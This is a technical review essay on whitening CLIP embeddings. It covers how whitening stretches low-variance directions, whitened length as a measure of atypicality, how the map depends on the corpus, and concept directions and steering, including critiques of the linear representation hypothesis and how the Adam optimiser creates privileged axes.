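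They found similar departures in six image encoders, including DINOv2, which was trained without text. So the wide spread of lengths probably has little to do with captions or CLIP's loss. That loss only uses cosines, so it couldn't control the lengths anyway.

### Weak directions take over the length

The most useful part of this analysis is a simple fact about where the length of a whitened embedding comes from. Take the k principal axes with the highest variance. Before whitening, their share of the average squared distance from the mean is

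(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so the share is simply k/d.

Ahnouch and Elaachak set k to the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. For captions in ViT-L/14, the effective rank is 67. These 67 directions carry 69% of the squared length before whitening and 9% afterwards. The share carried by the other 701 directions rises from 31% to 91%, although each of them varies little in the raw embeddings. For images, the effective rank is 95, and the share carried by the top 95 directions falls from 66% to 12%.

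Given these shares, an average strong direction has about 23 times the variance of an average weak one. Whitening divides the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation, so it stretches the weak direction nearly 5 times as much as the strong one. If adding "in snow" to a caption moves its embedding equally far along both, the step along the weak direction will be nearly 5 times as long as the other after whitening.

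Every whitening matrix makes the angles between embeddings less crowded by stretching low-variance directions. It treats these directions alike, whether they carry a rare concept, a quirk of wording or noise from estimating the covariance matrix Σ. Soft-ZCA limits the stretching, but it also leaves the angles more crowded.

How bad this is depends on what the weak directions contain. Ahnouch and Elaachak call the strong directions semantic and say that the encoder treats the rest as noise, but their proposition doesn't show this because it is only about variance. A concept that few captions mention will have low variance even if CLIP represents it well, and Acharya and colleagues' results on language models suggest that concept directions can lean towards low variance. It seems better to think of the weak directions as a mixture of concepts and noise that nobody has sorted out yet.

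They do share at least one signal. Ahnouch and Elaachak model an embedding as a strong part plus a weak part whose overall size depends on the input:

x = A c(x) + σ(x) ε

Here A c(x) is a combination of the strong directions, ε is random and spread equally in all directions, and σ(x) is a single number for each image or caption. If this is right, some captions should have large components along nearly all the weak directions, and others should have small ones. The test splits the weak directions into two halves and computes each embedding's squared length in each half. The two squared lengths correlate at 0.85 for captions and 0.76 for images, compared with −0.08 for artificial, normally distributed data.

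This also explains how coordinates can look almost normal while lengths vary so much. Let s be the squared scale factor for each input, with an average of 1 and a variance V. If all m weak directions share it, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 3V, but the variance of their total squared length exceeds the normal value by a factor of

1 + V(1 + m/2)

With V = 0.2 and m = 701, the factor is about 71, but the excess kurtosis is 0.6, which is hard to detect in 250 values. The real embeddings don't fit a single shared factor perfectly. For ViT-B/32 images, the two halves correlate at only 0.41.

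### Length as likelihood or as atypicality

Everyone involved agrees that a longer whitened embedding belongs to a more unusual input. They disagree on whether the length gives a probability.

The evidence for captions comes mainly from Betser and colleagues, who edited captions and measured how their likelihood scores changed. Replacing "woman" with "bride" or "Jenny" lowers the score, as does cutting off the end of a sentence. Removing names or places raises it. When they deleted all the nouns from MS-COCO captions, an intact caption scored higher than one without nouns in 94% of random pairings. For three language models, the figure was between 43% and 58%. The score also separates captions from ordinary web text almost perfectly. Long and short captions score about the same.

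So the length seems to measure how much a text resembles a typical image caption. This fits its only moderate correlation (0.33 to 0.48) with the probabilities language models assign to the same captions.

Ahnouch and Elaachak tested the idea on images by comparing the whitened length with an image's average cosine distance to its 20 nearest neighbours, a measure that doesn't assume any distribution. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.80 over the six encoders. Images that are unusual in one encoder also tend to be unusual in the others. The average correlation between the encoders' whitened lengths is 0.62, compared with 0.18 for the lengths before whitening. The whitened length is almost unrelated to visual complexity, at least as measured by how well an image compresses.

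Before whitening, typical images tend to have longer embeddings than unusual ones. Whitening reverses this because unusual images differ from the rest mainly along low-variance directions, which whitening stretches.

Ahnouch and Elaachak used whitened length to tell MS-COCO images from those of five other collections. For ViT-B/32, the outside image had the greater length in 89.5% of random pairings with an MS-COCO image. Using only the weak directions gave 89.6%, while using only the strong ones gave 41.4%, which is worse than guessing. The strong directions aren't always useless, though. They reached 80.1% when CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of objects, replaced MS-COCO.

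The whitened length works well for ranking inputs, but the probabilities it gives under a normal distribution are badly off. 31% of images and 33% of captions exceed a threshold that only 1% should exceed under that distribution. This is easily fixed by setting the threshold from the lengths of real embeddings. Using a smoothed estimate of the distribution of those lengths, Ahnouch and Elaachak got 1.0% for images and 1.1% for captions.

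In *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues (2026) state that the whitened length stands in for likelihood when the normal assumption holds, and they already convert each score into a percentile among real videos. They say they use percentiles to combine two scores with different scales, but this also avoids the threshold problem.

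"Atypicality" seems a better name for what the length of a whitened embedding measures. This length matters when looking for concept directions because the inner product of a whitened caption embedding with a readout direction grows with the embedding's length. A strange caption can get a high score for snow just because its embedding is long. Dividing the score by the embedding's length removes this effect.

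Unusual inputs still stand out by their whitened length when the raw embeddings are first rescaled to length 1. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that whitened lengths with and without this rescaling correlate at 0.99, so these inputs differ from the rest in their direction in the raw space.

### The map depends on the corpus

Whitening uses the mean and covariance matrix of a particular set of captions, so a different set gives a different map. Betser and colleagues tested this by swapping whitening matrices between MS-COCO and Flickr8k, another collection of captioned everyday photographs.

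Anderson–Darling scores, where lower means closer to normal, changed moderately when captions were whitened with the other dataset's matrix. Flickr8k captions averaged 0.626 with their own matrix and 0.735 with the MS-COCO matrix. MS-COCO captions scored slightly better with the Flickr8k matrix (0.574) than with their own (0.592). By this measure the matrix transfers quite well, and Betser and colleagues conclude that it generalises across datasets of the same kind.

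The likelihood scores of individual captions are less stable. Scoring the same captions with both matrices gave a correlation of 0.74 for MS-COCO and 0.88 for Flickr8k. For images, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.77. At a correlation of 0.74, the two sets of scores share only about 55% of their variance, even though both matrices come from captions of ordinary photographs.

Some of this difference may be estimation error. With 768 dimensions and a few thousand samples, whitening matrices estimated from separate halves of MS-COCO would also differ somewhat, and comparing them would show how much of the difference comes from the corpus. Betser and colleagues tested how sample size affects the normality scores. The full set failed the Anderson–Darling test when the matrix was estimated from 1,000 embeddings but passed with 2,000, and going from 4,000 to 5,000 made little difference.

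The subject matter of the corpus has a larger effect. Ahnouch and Elaachak compared six image collections: MS-COCO scenes, CIFAR-100, pets, flowers, textures and photographs of house numbers. The excess spread of whitened lengths differed about 9 times more between collections than between two samples of the same collection. In CLIP, the excess is greater for collections that occupy fewer directions.

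House numbers are an extreme case. Their ViT-B/32 embeddings have an effective rank of 9 out of 512, so after whitening, 98% of the squared length comes from directions in which house numbers barely differ. The same would presumably happen with a narrow set of captions. If the captions all describe dogs, most of the whitened space will consist of greatly enlarged minor differences between them, and the whitening map will not reflect how dogs differ from everything else.

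To find concept directions, it makes sense to compute the whitening map on text similar to the text being analysed, with enough variety to include the concepts of interest. MS-COCO captions are a convenient default, but they are all short descriptions of everyday scenes. Ordinary web text is easy to distinguish from them by the length of its whitened embeddings, so we shouldn't expect a map computed on MS-COCO to whiten other kinds of text.

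### What one covariance matrix misses

In July 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed that CLIP's embedding cloud consists of many clusters. A mean and a covariance matrix describe a normal distribution completely, but they describe a clustered cloud much less fully.

They whiten the embeddings with Σ^(-1/2), which is ZCA whitening, and rescale the results to length 1. Each embedding u is then a point on a sphere. They model the density on the sphere as a sum of K clusters:

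p(u) = π₁ C(κ₁) exp(κ₁ m₁·u) + … + π_K C(κ_K) exp(κ_K m_K·u)

Cluster k has a central direction m_k, a concentration κ_k that is higher for tighter clusters, and a share π_k of the embeddings. C(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The fitting procedure alternates between calculating the probability that each embedding came from each cluster and updating the clusters to match those probabilities.

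Yu and colleagues whiten before clustering because clusters fitted to the raw directions tend to line up with the long axes of the cloud instead of with groups of similar meaning. They use whitening only to correct the angles between directions and, unlike Betser and colleagues, don't assume that it makes anything normally distributed.

Their objection to a single normal distribution is that it confuses rare inputs with abnormal ones. A little algebra shows why whitening has this effect. If a cluster contains a share p of all captions, the distance of its centre from the overall mean after whitening is at most

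√((1 − p)/p)

After whitening, the center of a cluster with 30% of the captions can be at most about 1.5 standard deviations from the overall mean, while the limit for a cluster with 1% is about 10. Large clusters contribute much of the variance in their own direction, so whitening pulls them toward the mean. Small clusters contribute little, so they can stay far from the mean and get a low likelihood even if their captions are ordinary.

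To measure the problem, Yu and colleagues divided MS-COCO captions into those with frequent concepts and those with rare ones, then randomly paired captions from the two groups. The caption with frequent concepts got the higher likelihood in 78% of pairs with the single normal distribution and 58% with the mixture of clusters. They treat 50% as ideal, which is debatable because captions about rare things really are less probable. But the mixture is clearly better for flagging abnormal inputs without flagging every mention of an unusual animal.

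The mixture is also better than the normal model at telling MS-COCO images from unrelated ones. With a threshold that accepts 95% of MS-COCO images, the normal model wrongly accepts 68% of the unrelated images and the mixture 48%. When the MS-COCO images include only rare concepts, the rates are 75% and 33%. But besides having more clusters, the mixture ignores embedding length, and these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring length.

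If the cloud does consist of clusters, its covariance matrix is a sum of two parts:

Σ = (average covariance within clusters) + (covariance of the cluster centres)

Whitening equalises the total variance along each axis, regardless of how much comes from differences between groups of captions and how much from variation within them. For example, half the captions might be about food and half about sport, with the two groups centred at −3 and +3 on one axis and each having variance 1 along every axis. The total variance is then 10 along the axis that separates the groups and 1 along all the others. Whitening divides the coordinates on the separating axis by √10, so the distance between the centres falls from 6 to about 1.9, while the spread along the other axes stays the same.

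Food and sport are still as easy to tell apart along that axis, because the gap between them and the spread within each have shrunk by the same factor. But whitening shrinks this axis more than any other, so a cosine or distance over all 768 coordinates now gives it much less weight, even though it has the most obvious meaning of any direction in this example.

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue mathematically that the arrangement of points with the tightest clusters is never the most even one, unless every point has its own label. When they trained word and sentence embeddings on four classification tasks, the variances became less even as the clusters became tighter, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

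They conclude that a cloud can't have well-defined clusters and be even in all directions. That goes too far if "even" just means having an identity covariance matrix, because the food and sport captions have one after whitening and still form two clusters. The weaker claim, that evening out the variances makes clusters less prominent, fits both the example and their experiments.

A single whitening matrix also doesn't fit the variation within every cluster. Food captions may differ mainly in the dish, and sports captions mainly in the number of players. Whitening uses the same stretching factors for both, so neither group is white on its own. A direction such as "crowded" could have a large variance among sports captions and almost none among food captions, but Σ would contain only an average.

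Clusters and heavy tails remain after whitening because they involve more than variances and correlations. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* points out that no linear map can make the third and higher moments of embeddings (the averages of products of three or more coordinates) the same in every direction.

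## Why would uncorrelated axes make concepts easier to name and control?

Raw CLIP embeddings form an off-centre, elongated cloud, so directions for unrelated concepts can be nearly parallel. Their coordinates are also correlated, so moving an embedding towards one concept can change its score for another. If correlation causes these problems, removing it by whitening should give directions that are easier to name and steer with. Whitening works best when the concepts themselves are uncorrelated in the data.

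### Unrelated concepts that point the same way

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) illustrates the problem with three clouds of points. The first cloud lies far from the origin, so arrows from the origin to any two groups of points point in roughly the same direction. The second is centred and standardised but still elongated, so arrows to two groups near the same end have a large inner product, even if the groups have nothing in common. The third cloud is whitened, and the arrows to different groups spread out.

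CLIP caption embeddings have both problems, an offset and elongation. The offset accounts for almost all of their average cosine similarity of 0.51, and elongation alone gave the two captions in our running example a cosine similarity of 0.88.

The offset is easy to remove. It matters if you use the embedding of the caption "snow" itself as the direction, but it cancels when you subtract the embeddings of captions without snow from those of captions with it. The elongation remains after this subtraction. If adding "in snow" and adding "at a wedding" both move a caption's embedding along the same long axis, the two differences will have a high cosine similarity, although snow and weddings are unrelated.

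Chen and colleagues conclude that examples of different concepts should be nearly perpendicular. They also want the similarity between concepts to be small relative to the similarity within each concept. The second requirement is harder to meet, because whitening pushes nearly all captions apart. Whitening doesn't help distinguish snow from weddings if two snow captions end up as far apart as a snow caption and a wedding caption.

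### A step that moves two scores

Suppose that the first coordinate of an embedding measures snow and the second measures mountains. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8:

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

In these captions, one extra unit of snow comes with 0.8 extra units of mountains on average. The average change that goes with snow is therefore the first column of Σ:

Σ(1, 0) = (1, 0.8)

You would find this direction by comparing ordinary snowy captions with the rest. If you add it to the embedding of "a bus", you get mountains as well as snow. It also mixes the two when you use it to measure snow, since a caption at (0, 1), with mountains and no snow, gets a snow score of 0.8.

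Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix removes the mixture:

Σ^(-1)(1, 0.8) = [2.78, −2.22; −2.22, 2.78](1, 0.8) = (1, 0)

As a readout, (1, 0) measures snow and ignores mountains. ZCA whitening applies only the square root of this correction:

Σ^(-1/2)(1, 0.8) = (0.894, 0.447)

The result still has a sizeable second coordinate, so the snow direction doesn't lie on the first whitened axis. That axis also combines both concepts, since its value is 1.491 times the snow coordinate minus 0.745 times the mountain coordinate.

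But whitening also turns the pure readout (1, 0) into (0.894, 0.447), by the conversion rule for readouts. In the whitened space, the average change that goes with snow and the pure readout for snow are therefore the same vector. You can't find it by looking at single coordinates unless you rotate the axes so that one lies along it.

By the same calculation, the mountain direction becomes (0.447, 0.894). Its cosine with the snow direction is 0.8, which equals the correlation between snow and mountains. This holds for any two readouts r and s:

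cos(Σ^(1/2)r, Σ^(1/2)s) = rᵀΣs / √(rᵀΣr · sᵀΣs) = correlation of r·x and s·x

Whitening turns the correlation between two concepts' scores into an angle between their readouts. The readouts are perpendicular in the whitened space only if the scores are uncorrelated, so whitening doesn't make correlated concepts perpendicular.

### The link to linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis is a classical method for telling two groups apart. Let m₁ be the mean embedding of captions with snow, m₀ the mean of those without, and S the covariance matrix within the groups, assumed to be the same for both. The method uses the readout

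w = S^(-1)(m₁ − m₀)

This readout maximises the distance between the groups' average scores relative to the spread within each group. The difference m₁ − m₀ points from one group to the other, and S^(-1) turns the readout away from directions along which captions vary for other reasons.

Whitening uses the covariance of all captions together. If a share p of them mention snow, this is

Σ = S + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)(m₁ − m₀)ᵀ

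The extra term involves only the difference between the means, so replacing S with Σ shortens w without changing its direction. After whitening, the difference between the means becomes Σ^(-1/2)(m₁ − m₀), and the readout becomes Σ^(1/2)Σ^(-1)(m₁ − m₀), which is the same vector. So you can get the discriminant readout by averaging and subtracting whitened embeddings, without training a classifier. In the raw space, the readout and the difference between the means point in the same direction only if that difference is an eigenvector of Σ.

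The two vectors differ before whitening because a readout should ignore whatever else varies, while a steering direction should reproduce the change that the concept makes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this difference in image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*. They made pairs of images with and without an artificial concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph or extra brightness in an X-ray of a hand. The change in the network's activations within each pair gave them a true direction to compare against.

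In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the difference of the means was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Scaling the features first brought the weights closer to the true direction, but not as close as the difference of the means.

Whitening makes the directions for detecting and steering a concept coincide, but it doesn't remove correlated concepts from the steering direction. If snowy captions tend to mention mountains, the difference between the mean embeddings of snowy and non-snowy captions includes a mountain component in the raw space, in the whitened space and after mapping back.

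Matched captions such as "a bus" and "a bus in snow" avoid this. In our example, their difference would be (1, 0), with no mountain component. Multiplying this difference by Σ^(-1) gives (2.78, −2.22), a readout that lowers a caption's score for mentioning mountains. When concepts are correlated, the inverse covariance matrix therefore removes the unwanted concept from a difference between ordinary captions, but introduces it into a difference between matched ones.

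Both problems disappear when the concepts are uncorrelated. Suppose every centred embedding is a sum

x = s₁g₁ + … + s_d g_d

where g₁, …, g_d are independent concept directions, as many as there are dimensions, and the amounts s₁, …, s_d are uncorrelated with variance 1. The directions g can overlap as much as they like. Ordinary captions and matched pairs then give the same difference, Σ^(-1)gᵢ is a pure readout for concept i, and whitening makes all the concept directions perpendicular. In this case whitening does everything the argument promises.

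### A parallel argument for language models

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) develop a similar argument for language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model scores each possible next word by the inner product of a context vector and the word's vector. If an invertible linear map is applied to the word vectors, a compensating map of the context vectors keeps every score the same. Training therefore doesn't determine the cosine between two word vectors, and the inner product used to compare them has to be chosen on some other basis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues more generally that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

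CLIP has less of this freedom because it rescales every vector to length 1, and in general only rotations preserve that length. But its loss only compares images with captions, so training doesn't directly make the cosine between two captions meaningful.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable. Their principle is that separable concepts should have perpendicular directions.

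To turn this into a formula, they assume that a random vocabulary word's value on one concept tells you little about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof only needs the values to be uncorrelated, but it also needs as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions. The inner product they use is

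⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)^(-1) γ′

which is the ordinary inner product after ZCA whitening of the vocabulary. The theorem allows other choices as well, because it leaves one free number per concept. They set all of these to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing.

Multiplying a concept's readout direction γ_W by the same matrix gives a direction for steering context vectors, Cov(γ)^(-1)γ_W. Discriminant analysis does the reverse, converting a difference of means into a readout. The two differ because Cov(γ) describes the word vectors, which act as readouts here, rather than the context vectors being steered.

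In a test on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, defined using word pairs such as "actor" and "actress", the directions for most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, overlapped. Adding the male-to-female direction to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In a set of similar contexts, it raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

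Whitening is only partly responsible for separating concepts, because most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were already nearly perpendicular under the ordinary inner product. It did help in some cases. The direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts before whitening and much less afterwards. The English-to-French direction overlapped little with French-to-German before whitening and a lot afterwards, which makes sense because both involve French. In another model, Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product didn't reflect meaning, but the whitened one did.

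A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), covers concepts without natural opposites, such as "is an animal". It predicts that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular remainder. To test this on Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues whitened the vocabulary and used a variant of discriminant analysis to estimate vectors for 593 noun categories from WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations. As predicted, the remainders were nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors, though not with centring alone.

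Steering worked well on average. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the reptile-mammal change was 1.22 across word pairs, so many individual pairs shifted noticeably even though the shifts mostly cancelled out.

### Nonsense concepts come out perpendicular too

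According to two critical write-ups, these results would appear for almost any set of concepts. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reran the published code on lists of emotion words and five lists of random words. The random lists gave the same right angles as the animal categories. Words for joy also looked perpendicular to words for sadness, although the critics expected them to point in opposite directions.

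*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that random, untrained word vectors show the same geometry, and explains why. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular. Any made-up hierarchy of categories then passes the test. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 vocabulary items and only 2,048 dimensions, so this doesn't apply exactly. But random directions in d dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of

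1/√d

which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B and 0.036 for CLIP's 768 dimensions. Nearly perpendicular directions are what you'd expect by default.

The objection is right that low cosines are poor evidence of meaningful concepts, and it applies to CLIP as well. Whitening makes the problem worse because it shrinks the cosines between unrelated embeddings, whether the concepts are sensible or nonsensical. A drop in the cosine between "snow" and "elderly" after whitening is therefore very weak evidence that their directions are meaningful.

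One of the original authors replied in the comments that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the random spread. A positive value is reasonable because each vector contrasts one emotion with the whole vocabulary, and joy and sadness are both emotions. The critics were still concerned about what this means for steering between opposites.

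Park and colleagues also added controls to the 2024 paper. When they replaced each category's parent with a random category, the cosine between parent and remainder moved far from zero. This is a fair answer to the point about random directions, because if a child and its supposed parent were unrelated vectors of equal length, subtracting the parent would give a cosine of about −0.71, not zero.

A less favourable control shuffled the word vectors, so that "mammal" and "animal" stood for random words, and the right angles remained. This happens because every mammal word is also on the animal list, and that overlap alone produces a right angle in whitened data. Estimating each concept vector from its own random 70% of the words breaks the overlap. The real vectors then stayed nearly perpendicular, while the shuffled ones had cosines of around −0.2.

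This shows that words in a real category share a direction, unlike words in random lists. It is weaker evidence for whitening itself, because the comparison with centring alone used the full lists, where shuffled words also pass the test. The overlap between English-to-French and French-to-German is better evidence, since high dimension can't explain why whitening would bring two related concepts closer together.

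### Uncorrelated concepts can still depend on each other

Correlation only measures straight-line relationships. Suppose one axis measures temperature, with equal numbers of captions at −1 (cold), 0 (mild) and 1 (hot), and another measures extreme weather, with 1 for hot or cold and 0 for mild. Temperature determines whether the weather is extreme, but the two axes are uncorrelated because extreme weather is equally common at both ends of the temperature axis.

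Correlation between the temperature and extremeness axes makes them harder to name. The captions that score highest for temperature all describe extreme weather, so someone looking only at those captions could name the axis "temperature" or "extremeness". The correlation also limits control, because changing a caption from mild to hot also changes its extremeness.

### Some concepts really are correlated

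Most people with beards are men, and captions reflect this. Suppose half the captions describe men, half describe women, and 30% of the men and none of the women have beards. The correlation between "male" and "beard" is then 0.42, so accurate readout directions for them should be about 65 degrees apart after whitening.

Putting "male" and "beard" on perpendicular axes misrepresents who has a beard. Suppose a beard scores 1 and no beard scores 0, and 30% of men and no women have beards. If the male axis stays fixed, the beard axis has to subtract each group's average. Bearded men then score 0.7, women 0 and clean-shaven men −0.3, so women score as more bearded than clean-shaven men. The axis works better for steering, because a step along it adds a beard without changing the male score.

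Park and colleagues warn that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text, and they partly avoid this problem by sampling words evenly from the vocabulary. CLIP whitening normally uses natural captions, so their assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated doesn't carry over. A set of captions that combines every person with every feature equally often would come closer to meeting it.

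Concepts can have separate directions even if they are correlated. Trager and colleagues prove that, if the image embeddings span the space, CLIP's caption embeddings are sums of one vector per concept exactly when the concepts are independent given any image, according to the model's probabilities. "Male" and "beard" could meet this condition for each photograph and still be strongly correlated across photographs.

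Correlations may also be part of how a model organises meaning. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoder directions in language models lie closer together than chance would predict if they tend to be active together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces hierarchies to how often words appear near each other. In its account, successive principal axes separate categories from coarse to fine, even if concept directions aren't exactly perpendicular. If CLIP is similar, whitening would reduce the weight of broad distinctions relative to fine ones.

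### More concepts than dimensions

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but captions can express many more concepts, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, whitening three equally strong concepts in two dimensions leaves their lines 60 degrees apart, and the readout for each concept also includes half of each of the other two, with a positive or negative sign.

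This is much less severe in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*). The small overlaps still add up. If a caption contains 20 other concepts of equal strength, and their cosines with the snow readout are random with a spread of 0.036, they change the snow score by about 0.036 × √20 = 0.16 of one concept's strength. That is tolerable for a short caption, but the error grows with the number of concepts and is larger when they are related to snow.

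## Does whitening by itself single out meaningful axes?

Whitening doesn't determine the axes, because any rotation of whitened embeddings is also white. For 768-dimensional embeddings, a whitening matrix has 589,824 entries. The covariance matrix imposes 295,296 conditions on them, and the remaining 294,528 degrees of freedom correspond to a rotation that correlations can't determine.

ZCA whitening chooses the rotation by convention, keeping the whitened axes as close as possible to CLIP's original ones. This helps only if CLIP's original axes are meaningful. Otherwise, choosing a rotation requires information beyond the captions' covariance matrix, such as labelled examples of concepts, a statistic like kurtosis, or the images.

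### CLIP's loss has no preferred axes

Take any rotation R and replace every image embedding x with Rx and every caption embedding y with Ry. Since RᵀR = I,

(Rx)·(Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x·y

‖Rx‖ = ‖x‖ and ‖Ry‖ = ‖y‖

cos(Rx, Ry) = cos(x, y)

CLIP's loss depends only on these cosines, so it is the same for every R. Training could also have produced the rotated model, because each encoder ends in a learned matrix, and multiplying both matrices by R gives that model.

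Zhao and Li (2026) prove the converse in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* for embeddings that vary in every direction. A linear map that preserves all angles is a rotation times a scale factor, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 removes that factor, leaving only rotations. Zhao and Li conclude that individual CLIP coordinates have no intrinsic meaning.

The embedding spaces of separately trained models seem to be roughly rotations of each other. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of image-text models, including CLIP models trained on different data. After centring, a single rotation mapped one model's embeddings approximately onto the other's. Gupta and colleagues fitted this rotation on images alone, and it also aligned the caption embeddings.

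ZCA-whitened coordinates depend on the arbitrary rotation of CLIP's embedding space. If CLIP had learned Rx instead of x, where R is a rotation, the covariance matrix would be RΣRᵀ, the ZCA matrix would be RΣ^(-1/2)Rᵀ, and each whitened embedding would be Rz instead of z. A label such as "snow" for the 200th ZCA coordinate would then be wrong, although the model would behave identically. PCA whitening avoids this problem because the principal axes rotate with the data, so the coordinates stay the same apart from their signs. The PCA coordinates still depend on which captions were used to compute Σ.

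### Training can still favour some axes

The proof covers only the loss, and the optimiser may still treat the axes differently. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with Adam, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size.

The direction Adam takes in training depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ordinary gradient descent moves along (3, 1) whatever axes we use. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, so it moves along (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes.

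*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that, in general, Adam treats two sets of axes alike only if they differ by reordering and sign flips. Singh tested this on attention layers, where the scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, so a rotation that preserves the product leaves the scores unchanged. Two copies of a transformer that differed by such a rotation kept the same product under gradient descent. Under Adam, their products diverged at the first step and were 56% apart by the end of training.

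CLIP's final matrices have the same structure. *IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image and a caption interact only through the product of the two projection matrices, and each row of those matrices belongs to one embedding coordinate. So Adam could well have made CLIP's axes different from other directions in the embedding space.

In language models, such a mark can be large. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. In their model it had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would contribute a little to every coordinate, and the coordinates of a single vector would look like draws from a normal distribution. The actual coordinates had far heavier tails, which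 disappeared when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation. They ruled out layer normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors, so they suspected the Adam optimiser.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same small language model twice. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that works in rotated axes and brings the kurtosis close to that of a normal distribution without hurting performance.

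Favoured axes therefore look like a side effect that models don't need. But Adam works better with some choices of axes than others. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that random rotations of the parameter space made Adam train transformers worse, while certain structured rotations did no harm or even helped.

A favoured axis might not represent a concept. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders align with the extreme coordinates, but give no numbers.

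For CLIP itself, the clearest sign of favoured axes is the modality gap. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) compared each coordinate's mean over images with its mean over captions. The two means were similar for most coordinates but very different for a few. Those few varied a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other. In randomly chosen axes, the gap would spread over all the coordinates. Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82, so each of the 512 coordinates would typically differ by only about 0.036.

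CLIP's own axes aren't random, but the coordinates that stand out reflect the difference between images and captions, which doesn't help find a concept like snow. Centring the captions removes their offset, and whitening gives those coordinates the same variance as all the others. Any favoured axes that remain can be detected only from the shape of the distribution along them.

### Coordinates look more or less normal depending on the axes

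Kurtosis is a natural place to look. Suppose one axis recorded only whether a caption mentions snow, and 5% of captions did. The excess kurtosis of a yes-or-no variable with probability p is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

which is about 15 here. If a coordinate instead added up 100 independent concepts of this kind with equal weights, its excess kurtosis would be 15/100 = 0.15, and it would look almost normal. A near-normal coordinate therefore suggests a mixture of many features. This is only a hint, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, a feature could itself be normally distributed. Temperature might be, for example.

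Ahnouch and Elaachak also measured how the shape changes with the choice of axes, using their ViT-L/14 embeddings of MS-COCO:

| Axes | Mean Anderson–Darling score, images | Excess kurtosis, images | Excess kurtosis, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 0.4366 | not given | not given |
| Principal axes | 0.4951 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| "Encoder's own axes" | not given | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Simulated normal data | 0.3885 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

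By the Anderson–Darling score, again for groups of 250 embeddings, ZCA coordinates are closer to normal than principal-axis coordinates, but clearly not normal.

It's tempting to read "own axes" as the ZCA axes, since ZCA keeps to CLIP's own coordinates. That reading is probably wrong. Ahnouch and Elaachak list the same image figure elsewhere under the heading "raw", and the numbers fit unwhitened coordinates much better. Their approximation for the mean Anderson–Darling score in groups of n embeddings is

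0.389 + 0.0017 n γ²

where γ is the excess kurtosis. Solving this for the ZCA score gives a kurtosis of about 0.34, far from 0.02. For the principal axes it gives 0.50, close to the measured 0.54, so the approximation seems good enough for this purpose.

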